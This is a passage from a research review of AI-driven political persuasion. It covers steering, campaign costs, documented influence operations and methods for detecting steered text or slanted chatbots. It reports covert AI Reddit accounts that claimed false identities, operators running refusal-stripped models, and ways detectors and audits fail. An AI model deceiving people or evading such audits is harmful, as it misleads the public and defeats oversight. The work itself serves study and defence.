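Other studies found that tailoring added little or nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts, also cited by Timm and colleagues, found GPT-4's messages equally persuasive with and without targeting. In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither targeting nor a conversation had much more effect than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the gain from personalisation most precisely, at 0.43 points, or about a twentieth of their average effect. None of the three methods they tried added more than one point, including the most elaborate, which drew on participants' attitudes, their written reasons and nine personal and political facts.

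Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the tailored text with:

| Study | Tailored text compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Human debaters | About 80% more persuasive |
| Tappin and colleagues | The best single message for everyone | 70% more effective |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Untargeted messages by the same model | No difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic message | Little difference |
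| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same models without personal data | 0.43 points more |
| Timm and colleagues | The same model without personal data | Lower, but within the margin of error |

The comparison with human debaters in the study by Salvi and colleagues combines any advantage GPT-4 has over a person with any advantage it gets from the data. Without the data, GPT-4 was still ahead of humans, but not by a statistically significant margin. The 80% figure also sounds larger than it is. If it refers to odds, as results from such debates often do, it would raise an even chance of winning someone over to about 64%.

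The result from Tappin and colleagues depends on knowing which message works best for which group, and that takes tests on real people. A language model given a list of someone's traits has to guess, and it can easily guess badly. In the experiment by Timm and colleagues, much of the text in GPT-4o-mini's personalised replies expressed empathy or restated people's opinions, which left less room for facts.

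That experiment had only 33 participants, who each had six debates or written arguments. On a seven-point scale, the plain debates moved people by 0.78 points and the personalised ones by 0.48. But each average had a margin of error of about 0.46, equivalent to nearly 8 points on a 100-point scale. A gain of the size that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would be too small to detect in this study. The most successful approach combined personal data, invented statistics and a planning discussion among three copies of the model. It moved people by 1.15 points, but the design doesn't show how much each element contributed.

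The kind of personal data also differs between the studies. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the participant's political affiliation. Timm and colleagues instead gave their model a profession, a country and the results of a short personality test. They asked about subjects such as space tourism, where someone's profession is unlikely to reveal much about their objections. But the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues used the richest data, and it added less than half a point, so the kind of data can't be the whole explanation.

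Personal data probably adds little in a conversation partly because people say what bothers them and the model answers, so it adapts to the individual even without that data. A one-way message can't do this, so targeting could help more there, but the null result from Hackenburg and Margetts shows that it doesn't always help.

### Tailoring the argument to the sponsor

Fitting the text to the sponsor's position determines which way people's views move, and whether the model argues at all. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, telling a model which side to argue made a difference of more than 10 points, while telling it about the reader made a difference of less than half a point. This suggests that a model's refusal to argue the sponsor's side is a much bigger problem for an operator than a lack of data on the audience.

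But this gain comes once, when a model starts to argue for the intended side. None of these trials tested whether text that matches a sponsor's position more closely persuades more people, and there is little reason to expect that it would. With a closer match, the people persuaded support the sponsor's bill instead of a similar one. That matters to the sponsor, but it doesn't add to the number of people persuaded.

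Which side a model argues may affect persuasion more than tailoring does. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 points when it argued for the two policies and lowered it by 12 points when it argued against them. The model always argued against the participant's original view, so the two figures come from different groups, and the people who originally opposed the policies may have been easier to persuade.

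Steering can also do both kinds of tailoring at once. Kim and colleagues' model, for example, backed the nuclear energy law with reasons suited to the left or the right. This is close to moral reframing, which did worse than a plain instruction to persuade in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because those trials used prompts rather than steering and the two versions of the nuclear essay also differed in their facts. Still, it gives no reason to expect a large gain from this kind of tailoring.

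### What readers notice in steered text

None of the persuasion trials above used text from a model under activation steering. The closest study is *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, in which Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested how people perceive such text. The researchers steered a modified version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions, using vectors made from Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Then 190 people rated, from 0 to 7, the emotions in the answers and how easy the answers were to understand.

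People noticed the change for five of the six emotions. Their average ratings of the intended emotion were:

| Emotion | Unsteered | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Joy peaked at 4.63 at the second-strongest setting. The answers also became harder to understand as the strength increased. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which strengthened the emotions but kept the text comprehensible. They excluded strengths above 0.35 from the study because these often badly damaged the text in early tests.

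The study also checked whether a language model can stand in for human readers. Ratings of text quality by people and by a model had an average correlation of 0.78, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. This is reassuring for most, but not all, of the steering experiments that a model scored.

Diallo and colleagues describe their work as the first human evaluation of steering for emotional tone. Kim and colleagues had already asked people to judge the slant of a few steered political essays. Readers can therefore recognise the changes in tone and political slant that steering makes to a text. Neither study measured whether the texts changed readers' own feelings or views. Diallo and colleagues told participants to rate the emotion a text conveyed, not what they felt themselves. Such ratings don't measure persuasion, because a reader can give a text the highest score for fear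 without being afraid, or recognise an argument as conservative without agreeing with it.

### What carries over to a steered open-weight model

The trials show that the small models used in steering experiments can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only for general conversation, and it moved opinion by about 6 points when they instructed it to persuade. They then had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, called a reward model, picked one by scoring how persuasive each was likely to be. This raised the effect to about 9 points, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on closed models.

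However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how much people's views changed. Few propagandists have data like that, and the team behind the experiments with debaters keeps most of its transcripts private, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. The simpler method of fine-tuning Llama on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations brought no measurable gain. Fine-tuning on written arguments did help in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, but they compared the result with a model trained only on conspiracy websites, which may have been easier to improve on.

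A steering vector for a viewpoint changes which side the model takes. If persuasion depends mostly on how much relevant information a text contains, changing sides doesn't make the text more persuasive, because an essay with ten facts against rent control contains no more information than one with ten facts in favour. Steering would increase persuasion only where the unsteered model would have refused or given both sides equal space. It could produce a one-sided answer in those cases, and the gain could be large, but instructing the model to argue one side usually has the same effect.

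Steering could make a text less persuasive. In tests by Adarsh and colleagues, steering weakened the support for claims more often than it strengthened it. If steering cut the number of claims in a conversation from ten to seven, then at 0.30 points per claim the conversation would lose about 0.9 points of persuasive effect, twice what personalisation added. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from a correlation and the trials used prompted models rather than steered ones. An operator might restore the lost claims by asking for facts in the prompt, or by adding a second vector for the use of evidence, as Adarsh and colleagues did for other qualities.

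A small model would get many of those facts wrong. In the trials, about 30% of the small Llama model's claims were inaccurate. These errors would do an operator little harm in a private conversation, because participants rarely noticed false claims. A public post is riskier, especially if it contains an invented quotation like those from Tam's steered Llama.

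## What a persuasion campaign costs and where cheap text helps

Writing is a small part of what a campaign spends to change someone's mind. The campaign also has to reach people and hold their attention, and language models have done little to lower that cost. Cheap text therefore helps most when an operator already has an audience.

### What it costs to change one mind

In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues priced each step. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk with a political chatbot. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the model (inference) cost only about $0.05 per conversation.

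They took the persuasive effect from a survey experiment on college fees for immigrants without legal status. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points straight afterwards and about 5 points a month later. At 5 points, a campaign has to pay for 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter:

($3.63 + $0.05) / 0.05 = about $74

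If inference were free, the cost per supporter would be $3.63 / 0.05, or about $73. Whatever models cost in late 2026, a lower price can save this campaign at most a dollar per supporter. A model ten times as expensive would raise the cost only to $83.

A more persuasive model would save much more. Raising the lasting effect from 5 to 6 points would lower the cost to about $61. In the later benchmark by some of the same researchers, newer models raised support for the same policy by 20 points immediately after the conversation. If the same share of that effect lasted a month, the cost would fall to about $48.

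Steering hardly affects this sum, because replacing a prompt with a vector could save only a fraction of the five cents.

Chen and colleagues also tried offering people $1 to talk with the chatbot, and they priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay:

| How the campaign finds people | Cost per conversation | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
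| Meta advertisement, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The $53 figure is on the low side because it counts everyone who typed at least one message. Counting only people who typed at least two raises it to $73.

### The assumption that decides the comparison

Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional campaigning costs $100 per supporter. They based this on YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which practitioners said cost about $0.05 per view around the 2024 US election. In the survey experiment, a video of a human advocate was about as persuasive as the chatbot, but people pay less attention to advertisements at home than to a video in a study. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in a real campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% because field experiments often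 find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Applying the same reduction to both methods gives very different costs per supporter:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot (Meta advertisement, no reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | about $7,360 |
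| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. If the median expert's estimate for advertisements is right, they are cheaper than the chatbot even if the chatbot keeps its full effect.

Someone who chooses to start a conversation is already paying attention, which is a good reason to discount the chatbot less. But Chen and colleagues found that people from Prolific engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people who came through Meta, and acknowledge that they may have overstated its effect. The $74 estimate is therefore probably too low for the model they tested.

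Finding enough people is also difficult. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so having the chatbot talk to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of a reward, and only 73 typed two or more messages. Showing the same offer to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 supporters, or about four per 10,000 people who see it. A month of YouTube advertisements seen by 42 million people would gain about 21,000, or about five per 10,000.

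### Operators who already have an audience

If a campaign pays only for inference and not for advertising, a 5-point effect costs $0.05 / 0.05, or $1 per supporter. Text is then the only cost, so halving its price halves the total.

A campaign can avoid paying for advertising by posting where people are already arguing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Reddit later banned the accounts and let the moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 archived comments from 33 accounts.

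For each post, the Zurich team's system wrote 16 replies, and a language model chose the best in a tournament. Few campaigns could afford to pay people to write 16 drafts and discard 15. Even if each draft had cost $0.05, as much as a whole conversation in the Meta experiment, all 16 would have cost $0.80, less than a quarter of the advertising cost per conversation.

The team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed minds on the forum. Viewpoint steering would have helped little, because the accounts had to argue against whatever opinion each person had posted.

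Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments cited outside sources and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a model doesn't have. In 43%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. Earlier studies of the forum found that in most human counter-arguments the writer claims no authority, though those comments came from different threads.

Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, or at most three a month. This is the best evidence that covert AI accounts can change minds outside a paid study. But a delta records only what someone says at the time, and people come to this forum to have their views challenged. The archive also has no control group, so we can't use it to estimate a persuasive effect for the cost calculation.

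Cheap text also helps an operator reply to people who comment on a post or write to a campaign. In the experiment on college fees, the chatbot wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, which would take a volunteer several minutes to type. A model can hold thousands of these conversations at once. However, people who contact a campaign may already agree with it, so the 5-point effect may not apply to them.

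The operator of a popular chatbot has the biggest advantage. It already has an audience and pays for inference, so slanting some answers would add almost nothing to its costs. However, the eight-week covert trial suggests the effect would be small. Steering would be no cheaper for this than a system prompt.

### The penalty for using AI openly

A campaign that uses AI openly may face drawbacks that these cost estimates leave out. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade.

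On seven-point scales, describing the contact as an AI chatbot instead of a person changed the average ratings as follows:

| Rating | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
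| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

All of these differences except those in willingness were statistically significant. People thought worse of the campaign for using AI but were no less willing to talk to it. An openly persuasive aim raised the sense of threat much more than AI did, by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK. AI did not make the reaction to persuasion worse in either country, contrary to what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected.

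These results suggest that using AI doesn't make it harder to find people to talk to, though it may reduce trust in the campaign. But participants only imagined the contact, and stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. Average willingness was near the middle of the scale in both countries, while fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid offer on Meta typed at least two messages.

Hiding the use of AI would avoid the penalty until someone exposed it, but would not necessarily make the conversation more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself to participants as a human or an AI.

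### What documented operations achieved

Threat reports by AI companies and security firms show how propagandists have used language models. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but text quality is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

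Investigators often rate such operations on the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and doesn't spread, to 6. Recorded Future, a security company, rated the operation known as CopyCop, and OpenAI rated the others below:

| Operation | Where the text came from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about US technology and tariffs (China) | ChatGPT | 1 |
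| International Burke Institute (Russia) | ChatGPT and copied articles | Low 3 |
| Rybar (Russia) | ChatGPT, among other sources | High 3 |
| CopyCop (Russia) | Self-hosted Llama 3 models | Usually 3 or 4, once 5 |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | ChatGPT and other AI tools | 4 |
| Social Research Center (Russia) | Largely local employees, with some use of ChatGPT | 5 |

The weakest of these operations relied on new accounts with few or no followers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most of the posts about technology and tariffs got little or no engagement.

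The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community and had a website full of research. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. They also replied to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform, usually asking them to follow the institute's channel. Such replies cost almost nothing to write, yet the institute's official accounts had few subscribers.

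OpenAI gave its two highest ratings to operations that got other people to spread their message. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Even so, the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

The Russian Social Research Center posed as a Latin American think tank and employed local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the material the center published was these employees' own research. The center also spread fake audio clips, one of which led the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. Its success therefore owed more to its staff,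 its think tank disguise and the fake audio than to cheap text.

The ratings measure how far a message spread, so none of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind. When officials deny a lie, the public may hear the correction along with it.

### Why some operators run their own models

CopyCop is the best-documented operation to use open-weight models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 websites the network had set up that year, most of them posing as local news outlets. It concluded that the operators very likely ran copies of Llama 3 that other people had altered to remove refusals, hosting them on their own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

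The operators appear to have run their own models mainly for control. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the websites, complained in January 2025 that no good models existed for promoting Russian news. He wanted to train models "from the Russian perspective" and had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. Running their own models also freed the operators from Western companies that could refuse requests or close accounts.

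Most of the generated text was filler. Of CopyCop's 35 new websites aimed at Americans, only six had carried its own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 published news that a model had rewritten from real outlets. The main accusations appeared in deepfakes and staged interviews, which pro-Russian influencers spread. Cheap text helped make the websites look like newspapers, but the network depended on the influencers to reach people.

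The quality of CopyCop's articles was also uneven. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts its early output at more than 19,000 articles a month. Some later articles still contained the model's notes on how it had rewritten the text. Recorded Future suggests that altering a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would make such mistakes more likely. Steering can also damage a model's writing, so an operator that publishes steered text without checking it would face a similar risk.

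Chinese operators have also used free, open-weight models, but the operation still needed a large workforce. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI says these reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but based on the user's later status reports, the campaign appears to have gone ahead without it. OpenAI found matching posts on several platforms, none with much engagement. The most popular video it found on YouTube had four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. According to the user's own reports, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within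 days.

Open-weight models gave these operators a way around refusals, but not all operators have used them. The accounts behind the posts on technology and tariffs likely came from China and used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't allow access from there and capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI could not determine why they used ChatGPT instead.

### No documented use of steering

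None of these reports describes activation steering. CopyCop originally used prompts to give its articles a political slant, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*. CopyCop later moved to models without refusals and took an interest in fine-tuning. Removing refusals lets a model write on more subjects, but it doesn't set the position the model takes. CopyCop's models probably had about eight billion parameters, the same size as the models in the experiments by Tam and by Gurgurov and colleagues, so it probably had the means to try viewpoint steering.

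The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has used steering. OpenAI can examine what people do on its own service, but it learned about the locally run Chinese models only because someone also used ChatGPT to edit reports about them. Investigators identified CopyCop's models partly from notes left in the articles and partly from code that Dougan showed in a television interview. A steering vector leaves no instruction that could end up in an article by mistake, and investigators with only the published text can't inspect the activations that produced it.

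## Detecting steered text and steered chatbots

Researchers have built tests that show whether a machine wrote a text and whether a chatbot's answers have changed, and have trained models to report when they are being steered. They developed these methods on other kinds of text and tampering, so how well the methods work against viewpoint steering must mostly be inferred.

### Telling machine text from human text

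Most detectors work in one of two ways. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Social media posts are difficult for both because they are short and informal.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on the kind of posts a campaign might publish. They collected 1,000 human tweets on each of 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and had four models write 505,159 tweets on the same topics. In the most realistic version, they gave the model only a topic and a stance. They also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets to make it write more like a Twitter user. Fine-tuning took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents to $26.

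They tested the detectors on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Detector | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

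The unaltered models gave themselves away by writing long tweets full of emojis and hashtags, and fine-tuning removed most of these habits.

The classifier's results are a best case because it was trained on tweets from the same fine-tuned model it was tested on. A campaign would keep that model private. When the classifier was trained on tweets from the unaltered models instead, its accuracy on the fine-tuned ones was only 50% to 56%. Training on tweets from a closely related fine-tuned model worked better, but accuracy on one small Llama model still fell from 86% to 78%.

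Some newer detectors examine activations. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) uses activation steering inside the detector. An open-weight model reads the suspect text while the software adds a steering vector at a middle layer. Liang and Li train this vector to push the activations for human and machine texts further apart. The detector then checks whether the text's activations are closer to the human average or the machine average. It detects machine writing in general and can't tell whether the model that wrote the text was steered.

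With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, this detector caught at least 98% of texts by the model whose texts it was trained on. When trained only on ChatGPT's texts, it caught 83% of those by Claude Instant, an older Anthropic model. In a separate test, polishing the machine texts cut the share it caught from 96.7% to 23.6%. The texts averaged about 270 tokens, so the detector might do worse on tweets. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) uses a similar approach, finding a direction at every layer that separates human from machine text, and reports strong results on polished and rewritten text.

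Even a good detector raises many false alarms when machine text is rare. Suppose a model wrote 1,000 of 100,000 posts about an election. A detector that catches 96.7% of the machine posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones would flag 967 machine posts and 990 human posts. If polishing the machine posts cut the detection rate to 23.6%, about four in five alarms would be false.

Investigators can do better by judging whole accounts than single posts. If a detector flags 24% of an account's posts, compared with 1% of a typical person's, it would flag about 12 posts out of 50 instead of one or none. This assumes the errors are independent, which may not be true for a person with an unusual writing style. Dawkins and colleagues also recommend checking profile details, posting frequency and whether accounts act together. A steered model might leave further clues, such as invented quotations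 or the unnatural consistency Olejnik noticed in artificial characters.

Nobody appears to have tested these detectors on viewpoint-steered text. The closest evidence is about writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of 11 models along a direction for writing style. For eight of the models, the share of texts flagged by the commercial detector Pangram fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Steering viewpoint instead of style may not have this effect. Strong steering could even make text easier to detect, because it tends to add contradictions and repetition. To find out, researchers would have to compare steered and prompted posts in which the same model argues the same side.

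A detector's alarm would not show that anyone had steered the model, since prompted and fine-tuned models also produce machine text. It would not show deception either, since many people use a model to help them write in a second language. Dawkins and colleagues also warn that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others.

### Watermarks in open weights

A watermark makes machine text easier to detect by adding a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to label part of the vocabulary "green" before it picks each token, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about six. A text with 80 is almost five standard deviations above that, which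 would hardly ever happen by chance.

A company that runs a closed model can watermark everything the model writes. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain that this doesn't work for open-weight models, because users control the step that picks each token and can leave the watermark out. The developer has to build the watermark into the weights instead. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the methods available in early 2025 against changes people routinely make to downloaded models, such as compression, merging and fine-tuning. Most of the watermarks survived some of these changes, but none was durable overall.

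*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) gets better results by changing only the last set of weights, which converts activations into token scores. The change favours different green tokens depending on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase has much the same meaning, so it tends to keep part of the pattern.

To check a text, the developer calculates the probability of each token under the watermarked model and under the original, which it keeps private. The detection score is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. A token with a probability of 0.12 under the watermarked model and 0.10 under the original adds log(1.2), or about 0.18, to the total. A token with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.10 subtracts about 0.11. The watermarked model picks tokens of the first kind more often, so its texts get higher scores.

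On Llama 2 7B, with a 1% false alarm rate, this method detected over 99% of watermarked texts, and 91% after another model had paraphrased them. After someone fine-tuned the watermarked model to follow instructions, the method still detected all of its news-style texts but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The 70% figure is more relevant to a campaign, because a campaign would instruct the model to write posts and letters.

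Other methods also weaken as fine-tuning continues. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a detection rate of 70% after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500, even though it allows 5% false alarms. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, it still detected 60% of texts from one model and 66% from another, compared with 17% to 39% for earlier methods. However, someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep training the model.

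Steering would not remove OpenStamp's watermark from the weights. However, the method's green tokens depend on the activations, which steering changes, so the pattern in the text might no longer match the one the detector checks for. Bakshi and colleagues did not test this.

The OpenStamp watermark depends on keeping the original weights secret, so developers can't add it to models that people have already downloaded, such as the Llama 3.1 8B that Tam steered. A watermark also shows only which model produced a text, so the same one would appear in a student's essay and a propagandist's.

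### Noticing a change in a chatbot's slant

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question many times and compare its answers over weeks or months. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, do this with a statistical test that other researchers had designed to find out whether two services use the same system prompt. It is a black-box audit, and works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions about a topic. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment.
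2. The auditor asks the chatbot each question several times and saves the answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again, the same number of times.
3. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The software averages the old embeddings and the new ones, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
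5. For each question, the software mixes the old and new answers, divides them at random into two groups of equal size, and recalculates the similarity. It repeats this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with a similarity at or below the real one. If it is under 0.05, the auditor concludes that the chatbot has changed.

Suppose the old answers average (0.8, 0.6) and the new ones (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A chatbot's answers vary even if nobody has changed it, so this number has to be compared with the similarities from the random divisions. If only 12 out of 1,000 divisions give a similarity of 0.96 or less, the p-value is 0.012 and the change is probably real.

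The auditor needs several answers to each question for this to work. With a single question and three answers from each date, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, and swapping the two groups doesn't change their similarity, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five answers from each date, there are 252 ways to divide them, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008.

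Kröger and Barkett simulated three kinds of covert change, all of them to the system prompt. In the first, they added a religious belief, for example that the Bible is true. In the second, they made the model a believer in some conspiracy theory and told it to let this guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general and never about the conspiracy theory. In the third, they added a conservative Christian slant to the long system prompt that the company xAI had published for its chatbot, Grok 4. The test was right about whether the prompt had changed in 95% to 100% of cases:

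| Change to the system prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 95% | 95% | 98% | Not tested |
| Hidden belief in a conspiracy theory | 100% | 99% | 98% | Not tested |
| Slant added to a published prompt | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

Together, the experiments missed 10 of 454 real changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 cases where the prompt had not changed.

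Kröger and Barkett did not test activation steering. Their method uses only the model's answers, so it should also detect a steering vector that changes them enough, but nobody has measured how much is enough. A new religion or a belief in a conspiracy theory is a large change, but steering's main advantage over a prompt is that it can produce a slight lean, which would be harder to detect. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a lean half as large takes about four times as many answers.

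The test's need for a baseline is a bigger weakness. If the operator steered the chatbot from launch, the old and new answers would have the same slant, and the test would not detect the steering.

The test can also be too sensitive. Typing errors in a system prompt can trigger a positive result, and a routine model update could too. A positive result doesn't show which way the answers moved or whether the change is political, so someone still has to read the answers or score their political position. Frequent testing also requires a stricter threshold, because an auditor who tested an unchanged chatbot every week at the 5% threshold would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

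### Comparing a service with the original model

If a chatbot runs on an open-weight model, an auditor can download the same model and use it as the baseline. This would work even if the operator had steered the chatbot from the start.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take 100 ordinary requests that people have sent to ChatGPT. They send each request once to the API they are auditing and have their own copy of the model answer it 100 times. For each token in an answer, they find its rank among their copy's possible next tokens, with the most probable ranked first. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unlikely tokens scores high.

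They then compare the service's answer with the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. When the service runs the same model in the same way, the ranks from the 100 requests spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the ranks bunch together, the service is running a different model or running the same one differently. A steered model chooses words that are less likely under the original, so its ranks should bunch towards 1, though Zhu and colleagues did not test steering.

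They did test several other changes, including services that altered only some of their answers to avoid detection. Averaged over every share of altered answers, from none to all, the detection rate was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, 39% to 64% for models compressed to four bits per weight, and only 5% to 13% for milder compression to eight bits. The method also detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 examples.

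Zhu and colleagues then checked four commercial services. Two of them, both offering Llama 3.2 3B, gave answers that clearly differed from the original model's. The method can't show whether the cause was a slant, a compressed model or different settings.

An operator would struggle to recognise this audit, because each request looks like normal use and is sent only once. But the auditor needs the authentic weights, which rules out closed models, and must match the service's settings. Many chatbots also have a system prompt, and even a harmless one would shift the ranks. An auditor looking for viewpoint steering would also need to ask about politics, since a chatbot could be slanted on immigration and behave normally on everything else.

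In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of narrow bias using an automated auditor that wasn't told the subject of the bias. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B to prefer Fanta and another to prefer owls, and chose versions that showed the preference only when the subject came up. The auditor found the Fanta bias in 33% of its sessions and the owl bias in 37%.

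They then attached a small add-on to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model's token probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learned mainly the largest consistent one, the hidden preference. The original model with the add-on showed this preference much more openly, and the auditor found it in 100% of sessions for Fanta and 70% for owls. Larger add-ons and a full copy worked much less well, apparently because they also learned the smaller differences that had masked the preference.

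An auditor needs access to the suspect model's token probabilities to use this method, and many commercial services provide only text. The method also works only if the bias leaves faint traces in answers about other subjects. Training left such traces here, and a steering vector active in every conversation probably would too. If the operator added the vector only in conversations about politics, prompts about other subjects would not reveal the bias.

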